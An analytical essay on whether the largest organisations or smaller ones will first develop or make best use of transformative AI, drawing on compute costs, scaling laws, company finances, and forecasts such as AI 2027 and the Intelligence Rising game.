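# Will the largest organisations lead the way to transformative AI, or could smaller ones?

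## What counts as large, and what counts as the forefront

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. No system has yet done this. Forecasters often assume that a very large organisation will get there first, usually a giant technology company or a powerful state. They may be right, but evidence can't count for or against this assumption until its terms are clearer. "Large" can refer to staff, money or several other things, and "getting there" can mean building the technology or making the best use of it.

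Transformative AI is defined by its effects, so a set of fairly narrow systems that together remade the economy would qualify, but a highly capable system that was never used outside its laboratory would not.

The systems at issue today are models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Developers train a model by running it over huge amounts of data and adjusting the parameters until its output improves. Training a leading model is expensive, and the developer bears that expense before any customer pays. Running the finished model costs little per request, but for a popular model the total can exceed the cost of training. "Compute" means both the computing work for training, testing and running models and the chips that do it.

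Most leading developers keep their models on servers they control and sell access by the request. Others publish the parameters of their models, called open-weight models, so that anyone can download and run them. Either way, an organisation can use a strong model without training one.

### Four measures of size

Staff numbers are the most familiar measure of size, but they are a poor guide in this field. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). A mid-sized supermarket chain employs more people. While Anthropic's headcount rose a little more than fivefold, its quarterly revenue rose 86-fold, as Rai (2026) noted in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

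Part of the explanation is how much AI the staff can use. Anthropic calculates what its own use of Claude would cost at the prices it charges customers. Rai reported that this sum passed the company's monthly personnel costs for the first time in April 2026, and that it grew more than 250-fold between January and September, which at a steady rate would mean doubling every month. The comparison somewhat overstates Claude's side, since the list price is not what Anthropic pays to run the model and the personnel figure leaves out pay in shares. Pay in shares can be large. At OpenAI's British subsidiary, it made up about two thirds of salaries and stock combined in 2025, according to the accounts in Infobae's *cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026). Even with a generous discount for both, headcount leaves out much of the work such a company can do.

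Companies get revenue from customers and capital from investors who hope for revenue later. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.59 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). By the middle of 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still held most of the cash, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. In February 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a single funding round of $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank in *Scaling AI for everyone*. Its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

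Capital is a more useful measure of size for a project that must pay for training before it earns anything, but it is less reliable because it depends on what investors believe. In early October 2026, investors were discussing a value of $2 trillion for Anthropic. The company's public share sale in November implied about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it might yet issue, and the first trade the next day valued it at more than $2 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

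Compute is harder to count than money, since the organisation that owns a chip is often not the one that uses it. *AI Chip Owners*, by the research group Epoch AI, attributes most of the world's AI compute to the hyperscalers, the few companies with very large fleets of data centres, and finds that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. A company can also own more compute than it has available for its own models. Google's chips serve its laboratory, Google DeepMind, but they also run Google's products and the work of cloud customers, including Anthropic. The relevant measure of size is the compute an organisation can use for its own purposes, whether it owns or leases the chips. By that measure, Anthropic is very large. The Tech Portal put its purchase and lease commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, which is roughly 25 times its revenue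 over the previous twelve months.

States have a kind of size that no company can buy, because they can tax, forbid, seize and conscript. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document companies file with the American securities regulator before selling shares to the public, opens with the standard warning that the sale cannot go ahead until the registration takes effect. Investors valued Anthropic at more than a trillion dollars, but it still had to wait for the regulator. Legal and coercive power cannot be converted into dollars or chips, and a government with a very small AI budget may still be able to stop or take over a project on its own territory, though it may have almost no power over one abroad.

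### Building the best systems and getting the most from them

An organisation is at the forefront of AI development, or is a frontier developer, if its best model is among the most capable in existence. How close to the top a model must be is a matter of judgement. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines the results of many tests into one score. In October 2026, its top five entries scored between 54 and 58, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026). One of the strongest open-weight models, from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, scored 46, so Xiaomi would count as a frontier developer if the cutoff were 45 but not if it were 50.

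The forefront of use consists of those who get the most done with AI systems, whoever built them. No index ranks them. Spending is the nearest thing to a public measure, and it suggests that big companies lead. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each spent at least $100,000 on Anthropic's models in the year to September 2026, Financial Express reported, and Anthropic's five biggest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue.

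But $100,000 comes to $2 a person in a company of 50,000, barely enough to buy each of them a trial, and $10,000 a person in a company of ten, enough to change how everyone works. Spending per person, like total spending, measures input rather than results. A small firm could reach the forefront of use only in work where results don't grow in step with the number of people, such as finding a proof or designing a molecule. In work like handling insurance claims, the organisation with the most claims will achieve the largest total.

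Frontier developers are heavy users too, and they can use a new model before anyone else sees it. Outsiders can compete for the forefront of use if developers sell their best systems, but the same few organisations will lead in both development and use if developers keep them. Katja Grace (2014) discussed this choice in *Superintelligence 7*, a discussion post on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. She doubted that it would be much of a strategic decision, and expected one option to be plainly better once the situation arrived. As an example, she suggested that a lone inventor of writing should probably not have hoarded it to seize power alone, even though writing might have looked well suited to that.

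### Who works on a project and who controls it

Bostrom distinguished the number of people who work on a project from the number who control it. At Anthropic, where some 5,300 people work, the second number is a tiny fraction of the first, however one weighs the provisions that divide control. Anthropic told the regulator that its seven co-founders together hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. Any four of them can settle an ordinary question, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the board. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule that trust.

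The size of an organisation here means the people and resources at its disposal. A handful of people may have the votes to direct it, but they are not at the forefront of AI development by themselves, because they depend on engineers, who can resign, and on cloud companies, which own the chips. Grace made a similar point about the atomic bomb, in reply to a reader who suggested that the United States could have used it to dominate the world in 1945. She wrote that the country perhaps could have, but that any small group inside the project would have found it hard. The number of people who control an organisation does affect who would hold power once transformative AI exists.

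Grace added a third group to Bostrom's two, the people who decide what the AI does. They may not be the people who make decisions for the AI project. A company might sell versions of its system to many organisations, each adapted to the buyer's goals. The system could then be used everywhere while the company directed very little of what it did.

### Five organisations, measured

The table applies these definitions to five cases. OpenAI appears twice, as it was in 2020, when it released the language model GPT-3, and as it is now. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) gives OpenAI's latest quarterly revenue and a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Safe Superintelligence is the company that Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded in 2024. It is a neolab, meaning a young, researcher-led AI company with few staff and large funding that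 pursues new methods before it has much revenue. The ten-person firm is imaginary. None of the five has the powers of a state, so the table has no column for those powers.

| Organisation | Staff | Money | Compute | Forefront | Basis for the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Very large: well over 100,000 | Very large: revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars a year | Very large, and mostly its own | Development and use | Parent company's annual reports, as orders of magnitude; Epoch AI for compute |
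| OpenAI, 2020 | Small: a few hundred at most | Little revenue; $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019 | Large for a laboratory, and Microsoft's | Development | Company announcements and press reports of the time |
| OpenAI, late 2026 | Modest: about 4,000, a rough count | Very large: $10 billion of revenue in a quarter, $110 billion raised in one round | Very large, mostly rented | Development and use | Infobae; The Straits Times; OpenAI; Epoch AI |
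| Anthropic, late 2026 | Modest: 5,300 | Very large: $17 billion of revenue in a quarter, $81 billion raised in its public share sale | Very large, mostly rented | Development and use | IBTimes UK; The Tech Portal; Epoch AI |
| Safe Superintelligence | Very small: tens | No product revenue; about $3 billion raised by 2025 | Undisclosed | Nothing to judge by | Press reports of 2025 for staff and capital; FutureSearch for output |
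| Ten-person firm | Ten | A model bill of perhaps $100,000 a year | Whatever it rents by the request | Possibly use, never development | Hypothetical |

Google is the only giant by number of staff. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the world's leading developers, are medium-sized by that measure but among the largest organisations by capital. Safe Superintelligence has a tiny staff, but it has raised tens of millions of dollars per employee, which few organisations of any size can match. It is unclear whether it is near the forefront of development. FutureSearch found that it had released no model, paper or product by October 2026, and a launch rumoured for August did not happen.

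OpenAI in 2020 is the hardest case to classify, because people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether it was large. It led the field in language models and was small by staff or revenue. But someone who measures size by compute can call it large, because one of the richest companies in the world backed it and built the computers it used.

### Which came first, the size or the lead

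Today's leading AI companies are very large by most measures. Size may have given them their lead, but they may also have grown after taking it, because customers and investors put their money into whoever has the best model. Only an organisation that leads because it was already large supports the assumption that the largest will develop transformative AI first.

Anthropic fairly clearly reached the forefront of AI development before it was large, at least by revenue. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which many rankings placed level with or ahead of OpenAI's best model at the time. According to its accounts, its sales in 2023 were $41 million, less than those of many car dealerships. They rose to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, and reached $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

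Amazon and Google had promised Anthropic several billion dollars between them in 2023, before Claude 3 Opus existed, so measured by capital, some of Anthropic's size came before its lead. But the investors were betting on a lead they expected, based on their judgement of the team. The money could be a cause of Anthropic's success or an early sign of it, and the dates alone don't show which.

A better test is to look at organisations that had the resources from the start. Microsoft and Amazon both own enormous amounts of compute and have laboratories that train large models, but Epoch AI judges those laboratories to be much less advanced than Google's and Meta's. So size does not guarantee a lead, though it may still be necessary for one. A large organisation that cannot build the best model can still own part of a company that does. Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic were each worth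 more than $100 billion at the price of the public share sale.

Taking the lead can also make an organisation large, and its size can then help it stay ahead. OpenAI's early models brought in the money that pays for its present ones. If OpenAI goes on to build transformative AI, it will by then be one of the largest organisations in the world, but it will have got there by starting small and taking an early lead. Anyone claiming that large or small organisations will lead therefore has to specify when they are measuring size.

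### The claim to be examined

An organisation's size should be measured against that of other organisations before the transformative system exists and before gains from it appear in anyone's accounts. The start of the project that produces the system is usually a suitable date. A company founded next year could grow into a giant and build transformative AI a decade later, which would fit the claim that the largest organisations will lead the way but not the stronger claim that today's giants will.

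"Largest" refers to rank among organisations, on whichever measure a given argument treats as decisive, and the top few dozen in the world is a fair threshold. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who contributed a section to Grace's post, was instead comparing with the world as a whole when he treated a team with a billion-dollar budget as a small group. Anthropic can rank among the largest organisations even though it is small by Christiano's standard, with revenue over twelve months of about $35 billion, or some 0.03% of the $118 trillion that Mint gives for world output.

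Under these definitions, the claim is that whoever first builds transformative AI, or first gets the most from it, will already be among the largest organisations of its time. The claim could be right about building and wrong about use, or the reverse. It would be wrong about building if a neolab built the decisive system with a few dozen people and a few billion dollars, and wrong about use if a ten-person firm got more from a rented model than any corporation or government did.

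## How forecasts of advanced AI came to assume a large leader

The expectation that a very large organisation will reach transformative AI first is fairly recent. In 2008 and again in 2011, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson publicly debated how machines might overtake people, and neither expected a giant company or a government to lead. Yudkowsky expected a small team to get there first. Hanson thought many developers would share what they learned and improve their machines together, so no single one would get far ahead.

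### A small team with the right ideas

Both exchanges appear in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky had helped found the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2011 he used a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement", to sum up how he and his colleagues pictured the arrival of advanced AI. In this scenario, a team much like the AI projects of the day would find some deep new insights, combine them with other scientists' published work, and then work in private until it had an AI good enough at programming to improve itself. That AI would then build still better versions.

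He based this on a guess about how many more insights the field needed. He thought it was probably about ten, each the size of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality, though he admitted that this was largely intuition. He also argued that the design of the brain can't be very complicated, because humans have only some 30,000 genes for the whole body. If the field needs only ten more insights to build a thinking machine, a handful of gifted people might find them, and an employer with a hundred thousand staff has no great advantage.

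Yudkowsky's doubts about governments came from the same view. Nobody knew how to build a mind, but he warned that a confusing problem doesn't necessarily take a lot of work. Building a star, by contrast, is known to be hard because it takes an enormous amount of hydrogen. He thought building a mind would take bright researchers who didn't have to produce a progress report in two years to please whoever approved their grant, not more "warm bodies" or "warm computers". Governments had been very bad at this, he said, partly because the most senior people in AI were often those who had failed to build it for the longest time. He allowed that this might change within a few decades.

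Hanson doubted that a few insights would be enough. In 2008, in posts about an imaginary company that keeps its self-improving tools to itself, he wrote that most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users. In the later debate he compared the brain to New York, which is powerful because it contains so much, and predicted that a better-planned city in the desert would not draw people away. His objection applies to a corporation working alone nearly as much as to a basement team.

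*Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* (2013), a post on the forum LessWrong, questioned Yudkowsky's view that a body like MIRI could beat Google or the US Department of Defense. It attributed his view to a human habit of crediting lone geniuses with what large groups achieve, and gave the example of the atomic bomb, which took more than 100,000 people to build. But Yudkowsky thought extra researchers added little, because science seemed to him to have changed the world no more between 1970 and 2010 than in the previous forty years, despite a vast increase in the number of scientists. The post instead argued that scientific problems get harder, which would mean that a field needs ever more people just to keep up its pace, and this would favour large organisations. Both explanations fit the slow progress, and neither writer had measurements to show which was right.

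One commenter under the post made the argument that later became standard, suggesting that the easiest route to advanced AI was to "throw a ton of bodies and computing power at the problem", since evolution had produced intelligence without any philosophical insight. The commenter named China, America's National Security Agency, Google and the bank Goldman Sachs as candidates, perhaps 35 years on. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, also doubted that the institute would build most of such a system. Opinion among people close to Yudkowsky was therefore moving towards the view that large organisations would lead, before there was much experimental evidence for that view.

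### Bostrom's conditional answer

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), which Grace summarised with page references, Nick Bostrom wrote that the size of the winning project depends on the route to superintelligence (p. 83). A project that relied on something other than AI, such as biological enhancement of human brains, would probably have to be big. He thought the size of a successful AI project was less clear, because open research might accumulate most of the necessary ideas and a small team might then add the last few and put everything together.

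A small team of this kind depends on larger ones to publish their work. Yudkowsky acknowledged this in 2011, to laughter, when he said that his institute would keep its most important insights private and hoped that everyone else would release theirs. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues observed in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) that AI research had gone from very open to much more secretive over several years. Bostrom's condition for a small project has therefore become harder to meet, at least for ideas that the leading companies keep to themselves.

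Bostrom's chapter discusses large powers mainly as monitors and possible owners of AI projects. On page 84 he considered that states expecting an explosive rise in machine intelligence might want to monitor or take control of the projects involved. According to Grace's summary of the next page, a very large project might be easy to monitor, but a small one that its members designed to be secret from the outset would be hard to trace. The authorities might also fail to notice, for example if companies and academics fought the idea that their research was dangerous.

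So Bostrom neither assumed a large leader nor ruled one out. A state could take over a project that ten people had started and nearly finished. If one measures size at the start of the project, a small organisation would have led the way, even though the state would hold the result. In his reply to the chapter, Paul Christiano thought it more likely that large groups would overtake small ones, as they usually do with new technologies.

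### What the scaling results changed

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI published results that made the "warm computers" look much more useful than Yudkowsky had supposed. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez reported in *AI and Compute* (2018) that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling about every three and a half months since 2012. They did not measure how much the added compute improved the resulting systems.

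In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues measured how much language models improved with more compute. They trained models of many sizes and recorded each one's loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of a text. When they increased the compute and chose the best model size for each amount, the loss fell smoothly, roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cut the loss by about 11%. Some of the paper's trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The shape of the network, such as how many layers it had, mattered little within a wide range.

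Later in 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters as its previous language model. GPT-3 could do many tasks after seeing a few examples in the user's request, without further training. Developers now had reason to believe that a larger budget would buy a better model, and a curve they could use to estimate part of the improvement before spending the money.

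These results don't show that Yudkowsky was wrong about the number of missing ideas. The program that defines a modern language model is short, as he might have expected from the genome. But training the model takes an enormous amount of compute, which he left out of his argument from the number of genes. A few people may think of the method and still be unable to afford the training run. The results also don't show that compute is the only way forward, since a smooth curve for one family of models is weak evidence about a method nobody has tried. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, still takes seriously a future in which a new method needs so little compute that a small group could use it.

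### Games with four players

Strategy games about advanced AI have included the large leader in their set-up. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop exercise in which teams compete to develop transformative AI. The structured version, which dates from 2019, has four teams, "two representing states and two representing multinational technology corporations". In each turn, the teams choose policies and divide their research effort without knowing the others' choices, and a facilitator then works out the results.

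The three facilitators reported on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling nearly 200 hours. Theft of model weights or research secrets was one of the most common events. More than one team often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, so large leaders did not always produce a single winner. Players frequently objected when one company in the story grew rich enough to control the future. The facilitators thought these objections might reflect a failure of imagination and cited the East India Company as a precedent.

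None of this is evidence that large organisations will lead, because the rules don't allow anyone else to lead. Gruetzemacher and colleagues justify this restriction by arguing that power over AI is very unequally distributed, mostly because of "the enormous compute requirements of the latest frontier AI models". They also say that early free-form games included other roles, and that actors without advanced AI research of their own or the power to govern it had few moves and seldom affected the outcome much. But players who can't build a technology would have little influence in almost any game about building it. The result doesn't show whether a newcomer could acquire that ability during the game.

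Their reasons have also shifted. In 2019 they saw talent as driving concentration, since good researchers wanted to join those already at DeepMind. Then OpenAI, Anthropic and others became serious competitors, and compute became the main explanation. The facilitators read this as one long trend in which leading laboratories keep finding new sources of advantage. It could equally be a warning, because the advantage in talent looked durable until newcomers overcame it.

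The facilitators concede the main weakness. "We only focus on the actions of big firms," they write, while small startups were leading the development of the most innovative systems and producing the best products. Startups appear in the game as outside shocks, but no one plays them. Microsoft got a team largely because of its investment in OpenAI, on the assumption that the partnership would last. A breakthrough by a small laboratory could therefore count in the game as an achievement of one of the world's largest companies.

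### OpenBrain and its rivals

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, went further and wrote out one possible future month by month. Their leading company, OpenBrain, is fictional, to avoid singling out a real one. They "imagine the others to be 3–9 months behind OpenBrain". OpenBrain's size lies in its compute, which costs it $40 billion in 2026, and it is building "the biggest datacenters the world has ever seen". It is not as large in other ways. Its security in early 2026 is typical of a technology company with about 3,000 people, and its revenue for that year is $35 billion, close to what Anthropic took in over the twelve months before its share sale.

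The initial lead is an assumption, but the scenario contains an argument for why it might last. OpenBrain uses its models to speed up its own research. At first they make algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast as it would be without them, and a later model makes it three times as fast. By March 2027 the company runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, which together match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed. A company with more chips can run more copies, so it can improve its methods sooner and widen its lead.

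In the scenario, 50,000 AI programmers working at thirty times normal speed do the work of 1.5 million people, yet they only quadruple the pace of progress, because other parts of research slow them down and extra programming yields less and less. A rival with half as many copies might therefore get most of the speedup. It would still have fewer chips for experiments, and that is a stronger reason to expect a large leader than the number of AI programmers.

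OpenBrain's main foreign rival, DeepCent, is also a large organisation. It is a Chinese company about six months behind OpenBrain, and China has roughly 12% of the world's AI compute. The Chinese state gathers the best researchers into a collective around DeepCent and later steals one of OpenBrain's models. Russia also routinely steals research secrets, but gains little from them because it has no serious AI project of its own. This is one of the few places where *AI 2027* explains why access to another developer's ideas would not be enough for a weaker competitor. Other forecasts give a state the central role. In 2024, for example, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted an American government project.

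Policy documents can discuss market concentration without predicting which company will build transformative AI. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, written by a panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described a market in which high development costs keep most newcomers out. It warned that many sectors might come to depend on a few companies' models, so that one flaw could cause trouble in all of them at once. This account of the present market would stay true even if a company that doesn't yet exist went on to build transformative AI.

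### What the simplification leaves out

Including only a few developers makes sense when a scenario is about how companies and governments will behave once several of them are close to transformative AI. Four teams can fit in a room, and a story with forty developers would be unreadable. If small laboratories with good ideas soon have to sell themselves to large companies or depend on their computers, a scenario can also treat the startup and its backer as one player with little harm, unless readers want to know which of them had the idea or who would control the result. In 2024 Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubted that startups could keep competing without such partners.

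Assuming a large leader is more of a problem when people use these forecasts to judge who will lead. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, which can show how rivals react to each other but not whether they are the right rivals to include. If several forecasts start with similar players, their agreement about who matters is weak evidence. *AI 2027* asks others to write competing scenarios, and one with a small leader would be useful.

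Fixing the set of actors also makes it hard to see changes in who leads. OpenBrain could stand for whichever company is ahead, including one that was tiny a few years earlier, but the story begins after that company has become large. The teams in *Intelligence Rising* are developers and governments, so nobody plays an organisation that rents a model and does more with it than its makers do. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the game about who will lead in using AI.

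These omissions matter for policy as well as prediction. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend that governments look into nationalising AI companies early, so they don't have to improvise later. Officials who prepared with such a game would practise dealing with companies they already know, but not finding the small, secret project that Bostrom thought would be hardest to trace.

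## The argument from the cost of computing

The designers of *Intelligence Rising* left small organisations out of their game mainly because the newest models need so much compute. Many other forecasts of a large leader rely on the same reasoning, which has four premises:

1. AI systems become more capable when developers use more compute.
2. The compute it takes to build a leading system keeps growing.
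3. Only very large organisations can pay for that much compute.
4. Nothing else makes up for a shortage of it.

If all four are true, whichever organisation builds transformative AI will have enormous resources by the time it does. But it could have started small, then raised the money and rented the chips.

### What ten times the compute buys

OpenAI's scaling laws of 2020 related a language model's loss, its error in predicting text, to compute. Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind gave a fuller formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), after training more than 400 models of different sizes:

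L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict writing perfectly. The term with A is the extra error from too small a model, and the term with B is the extra error from too little text. The exponents α and β set how fast those errors shrink. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the compute is roughly 6 × N × D.

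Hoffmann and colleagues trained their own model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. The formula gives it a loss of 1.94, which is 0.25 above the floor. They advised developers to increase parameters and text in equal proportion, so ten times the compute means about 3.2 times as much of each. The loss then drops to 1.86, which removes 29% of the gap to the floor. This reduces the model's uncertainty from the equivalent of a choice among 6.9 equally likely tokens to a choice among 6.5. At the floor, the equivalent number would be 5.4.

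Each further reduction in loss costs more than the last. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into dollars by working out how many chip-hours a run needs and multiplying by the hourly rent. If a chip works at a quarter of its rated speed and costs $2 an hour, both within the ranges they use, Chinchilla's training would cost about $1.3 million. A run with ten times the compute would cost about $13 million and lower the loss by 0.07. Another tenfold increase would cost about $130 million and lower the loss by only 0.05 more.

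The formula's constants are uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, refitted the data and got different values. With those values, the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by about 0.05 instead of 0.07. The formula also covers only the initial training on text, not later training by trial and error or the compute a finished model uses when it works longer on a hard problem.

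Loss is also an imperfect measure of capability, because a small fall in loss can accompany a large change in what a model can do, and the formula can't predict which new abilities will appear. The first premise is still well supported for current methods, but it takes a tenfold increase in compute to make a clear difference. Under the formula, a developer with twice its rival's compute would have a loss only about 0.02 lower. The scaling law therefore gives a strong reason to expect the leader to have far more compute than a university department, but only a weak reason to expect it to have more than every other large developer.

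### The rising price of a leading model

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, studied 41 models released up to the end of 2023. Each was among the ten models with the most training compute when it was released. Chips lose value as better ones come out, so the researchers calculated the cost of each training run as the value its chips lost during the run plus the cost of energy. They assumed that a chip is worth 72% of its price after a year, so a $30,000 chip used for three months adds about $2,400 to the cost of a run.

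By this method, the cost of a leading training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. As a check, Cottier and colleagues priced the same kind of runs at cloud rental rates. The totals were about twice as high, but the growth rate was nearly the same, at a factor of 2.5 a year.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $40 million to train, the most of any model in the dataset. Buying the hardware for it would have cost about $800 million. A developer that had to buy its own chips and had no other use for them would therefore have needed about twenty times the cost of the training run. Cloud companies lower this barrier because they can rent the chips to someone else afterwards.

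For four models, Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of the whole project, including experiments and staff. Computing hardware accounted for 47–64% of the total, research staff for 29–49% (including pay in shares), and energy for only 2–6%. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the hardware cost of development rose from $4 million to $90 million and the number of listed contributors from 25 to 284, so developers had to spend much more on staff as well as compute.

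The researchers expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. More recent estimates suggest slower growth. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charted Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 and found that the most expensive run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. Starting from $40 million, this gives about $400 million, while growth of 2.4 times a year would have given about $740 million by then. Some of the difference may come from secrecy, since Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025. In April 2024, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year.

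The final training run is also only a small part of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released. A newcomer with only enough money for one large training run would therefore have a fraction of what OpenAI was spending to work out what to train.

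OpenAI's data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew faster than its power use because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that it grew about 17-fold over those two years. In 2025, roughly half of OpenAI's compute ran products for about a billion users. An organisation that only wanted to build the best system would not need that half, but it would also lack the revenue from those products.

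The companies that build the data centres spend even more. In April 2026, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, planned up to $725 billion in capital spending that year, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. Amazon then raised its plan from $200 billion to $220 billion, most of it for AI, as NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns* reported in July. By November, the four companies' plans totalled about $745 billion, based on the figures in LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, which also cites a Bank of America forecast that the hyperscalers could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027. That would be about $163 billion more than the cash coming in, so they would have to keep borrowing.

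This growth will be hard to sustain. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's AI compute and kept growing that much faster, they would be using about 80% of it within five years, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's supply. To keep up fourfold growth, the world would then have to more than double its annual spending on AI data centres every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI is already speeding up the whole economy dramatically. So the second premise fits the past decade well, but the cost of leading may rise more slowly from around 2030.

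### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Five American hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter of the total. All Chinese companies together had just over 5%, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026). The Chinese share excludes smuggled chips and compute rented abroad.

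These shares are estimates, because companies rarely publish how many chips they own. Epoch AI estimates how many chips have been sold from the chip makers' revenue and typical prices. It then divides Nvidia's chips, which make up most of the total, among the buyers. Nvidia has said that its biggest cloud customers account for about half of its data centre revenue, and Epoch AI splits that half using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. It converts every chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used chip, by comparing rated speeds, though rated speed is only a rough guide to how useful a chip is for a particular job.

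The rise in concentration is probably real, but its size is less certain. Epoch AI has also summarised the ownership data as a rise from about 60% to about two thirds. In the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia reported that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth, so the trend may already be weakening. By late November 2026, Epoch AI had not extended its published series past the end of 2025.

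Owning the chips is different from using them to build leading models. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. The five are OpenAI, Anthropic, the laboratories inside Google and Meta, and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's xAI, now owned by SpaceX). Epoch AI called these figures more tentative than its usual data.

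In the newer figures that Epoch AI published in September, the middle estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, but some were not yet installed. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38% of them. If it takes six months, only 12 million were running and the share rises to 51%. The five developers' share was therefore likely, but not certainly, under half.

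The rest of the world's AI compute runs smaller developers' models, open-weight models, research in fields such as biology, and the systems that choose what people see on social media. A newcomer could rent some of it, but only by outbidding the current users. The price of renting a chip for an hour rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause is demand from OpenAI and Anthropic.

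So the third premise is almost true of owning chips on this scale, but false of using them, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent theirs. Renting still takes a great deal of money. OpenAI reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The neolab Safe Superintelligence had raised roughly $3 billion by then, enough to cover OpenAI's bill for about ten weeks.

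### Knowledge as a substitute for compute

If most research spending goes on finding out what works, a developer that already knows can skip much of it. Rivals can learn from published research, rumours and the behaviour of a leading model, or train their own model on its answers (distillation). Denain and Wu expected followers to spend less on experiments, and so to put a larger share of their research compute into final training runs. They looked for signs of this in the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that went public in January 2026.

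MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute over a year, 23% of it on final runs, compared with about 10% at OpenAI. The higher share fits the prediction, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. But Z.ai spent $216 million and put only 12% into final runs, close to OpenAI's share. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% without its video models, though this somewhat understates it because the total still includes video research. Denain and Wu concluded that three companies were too few to settle the matter.

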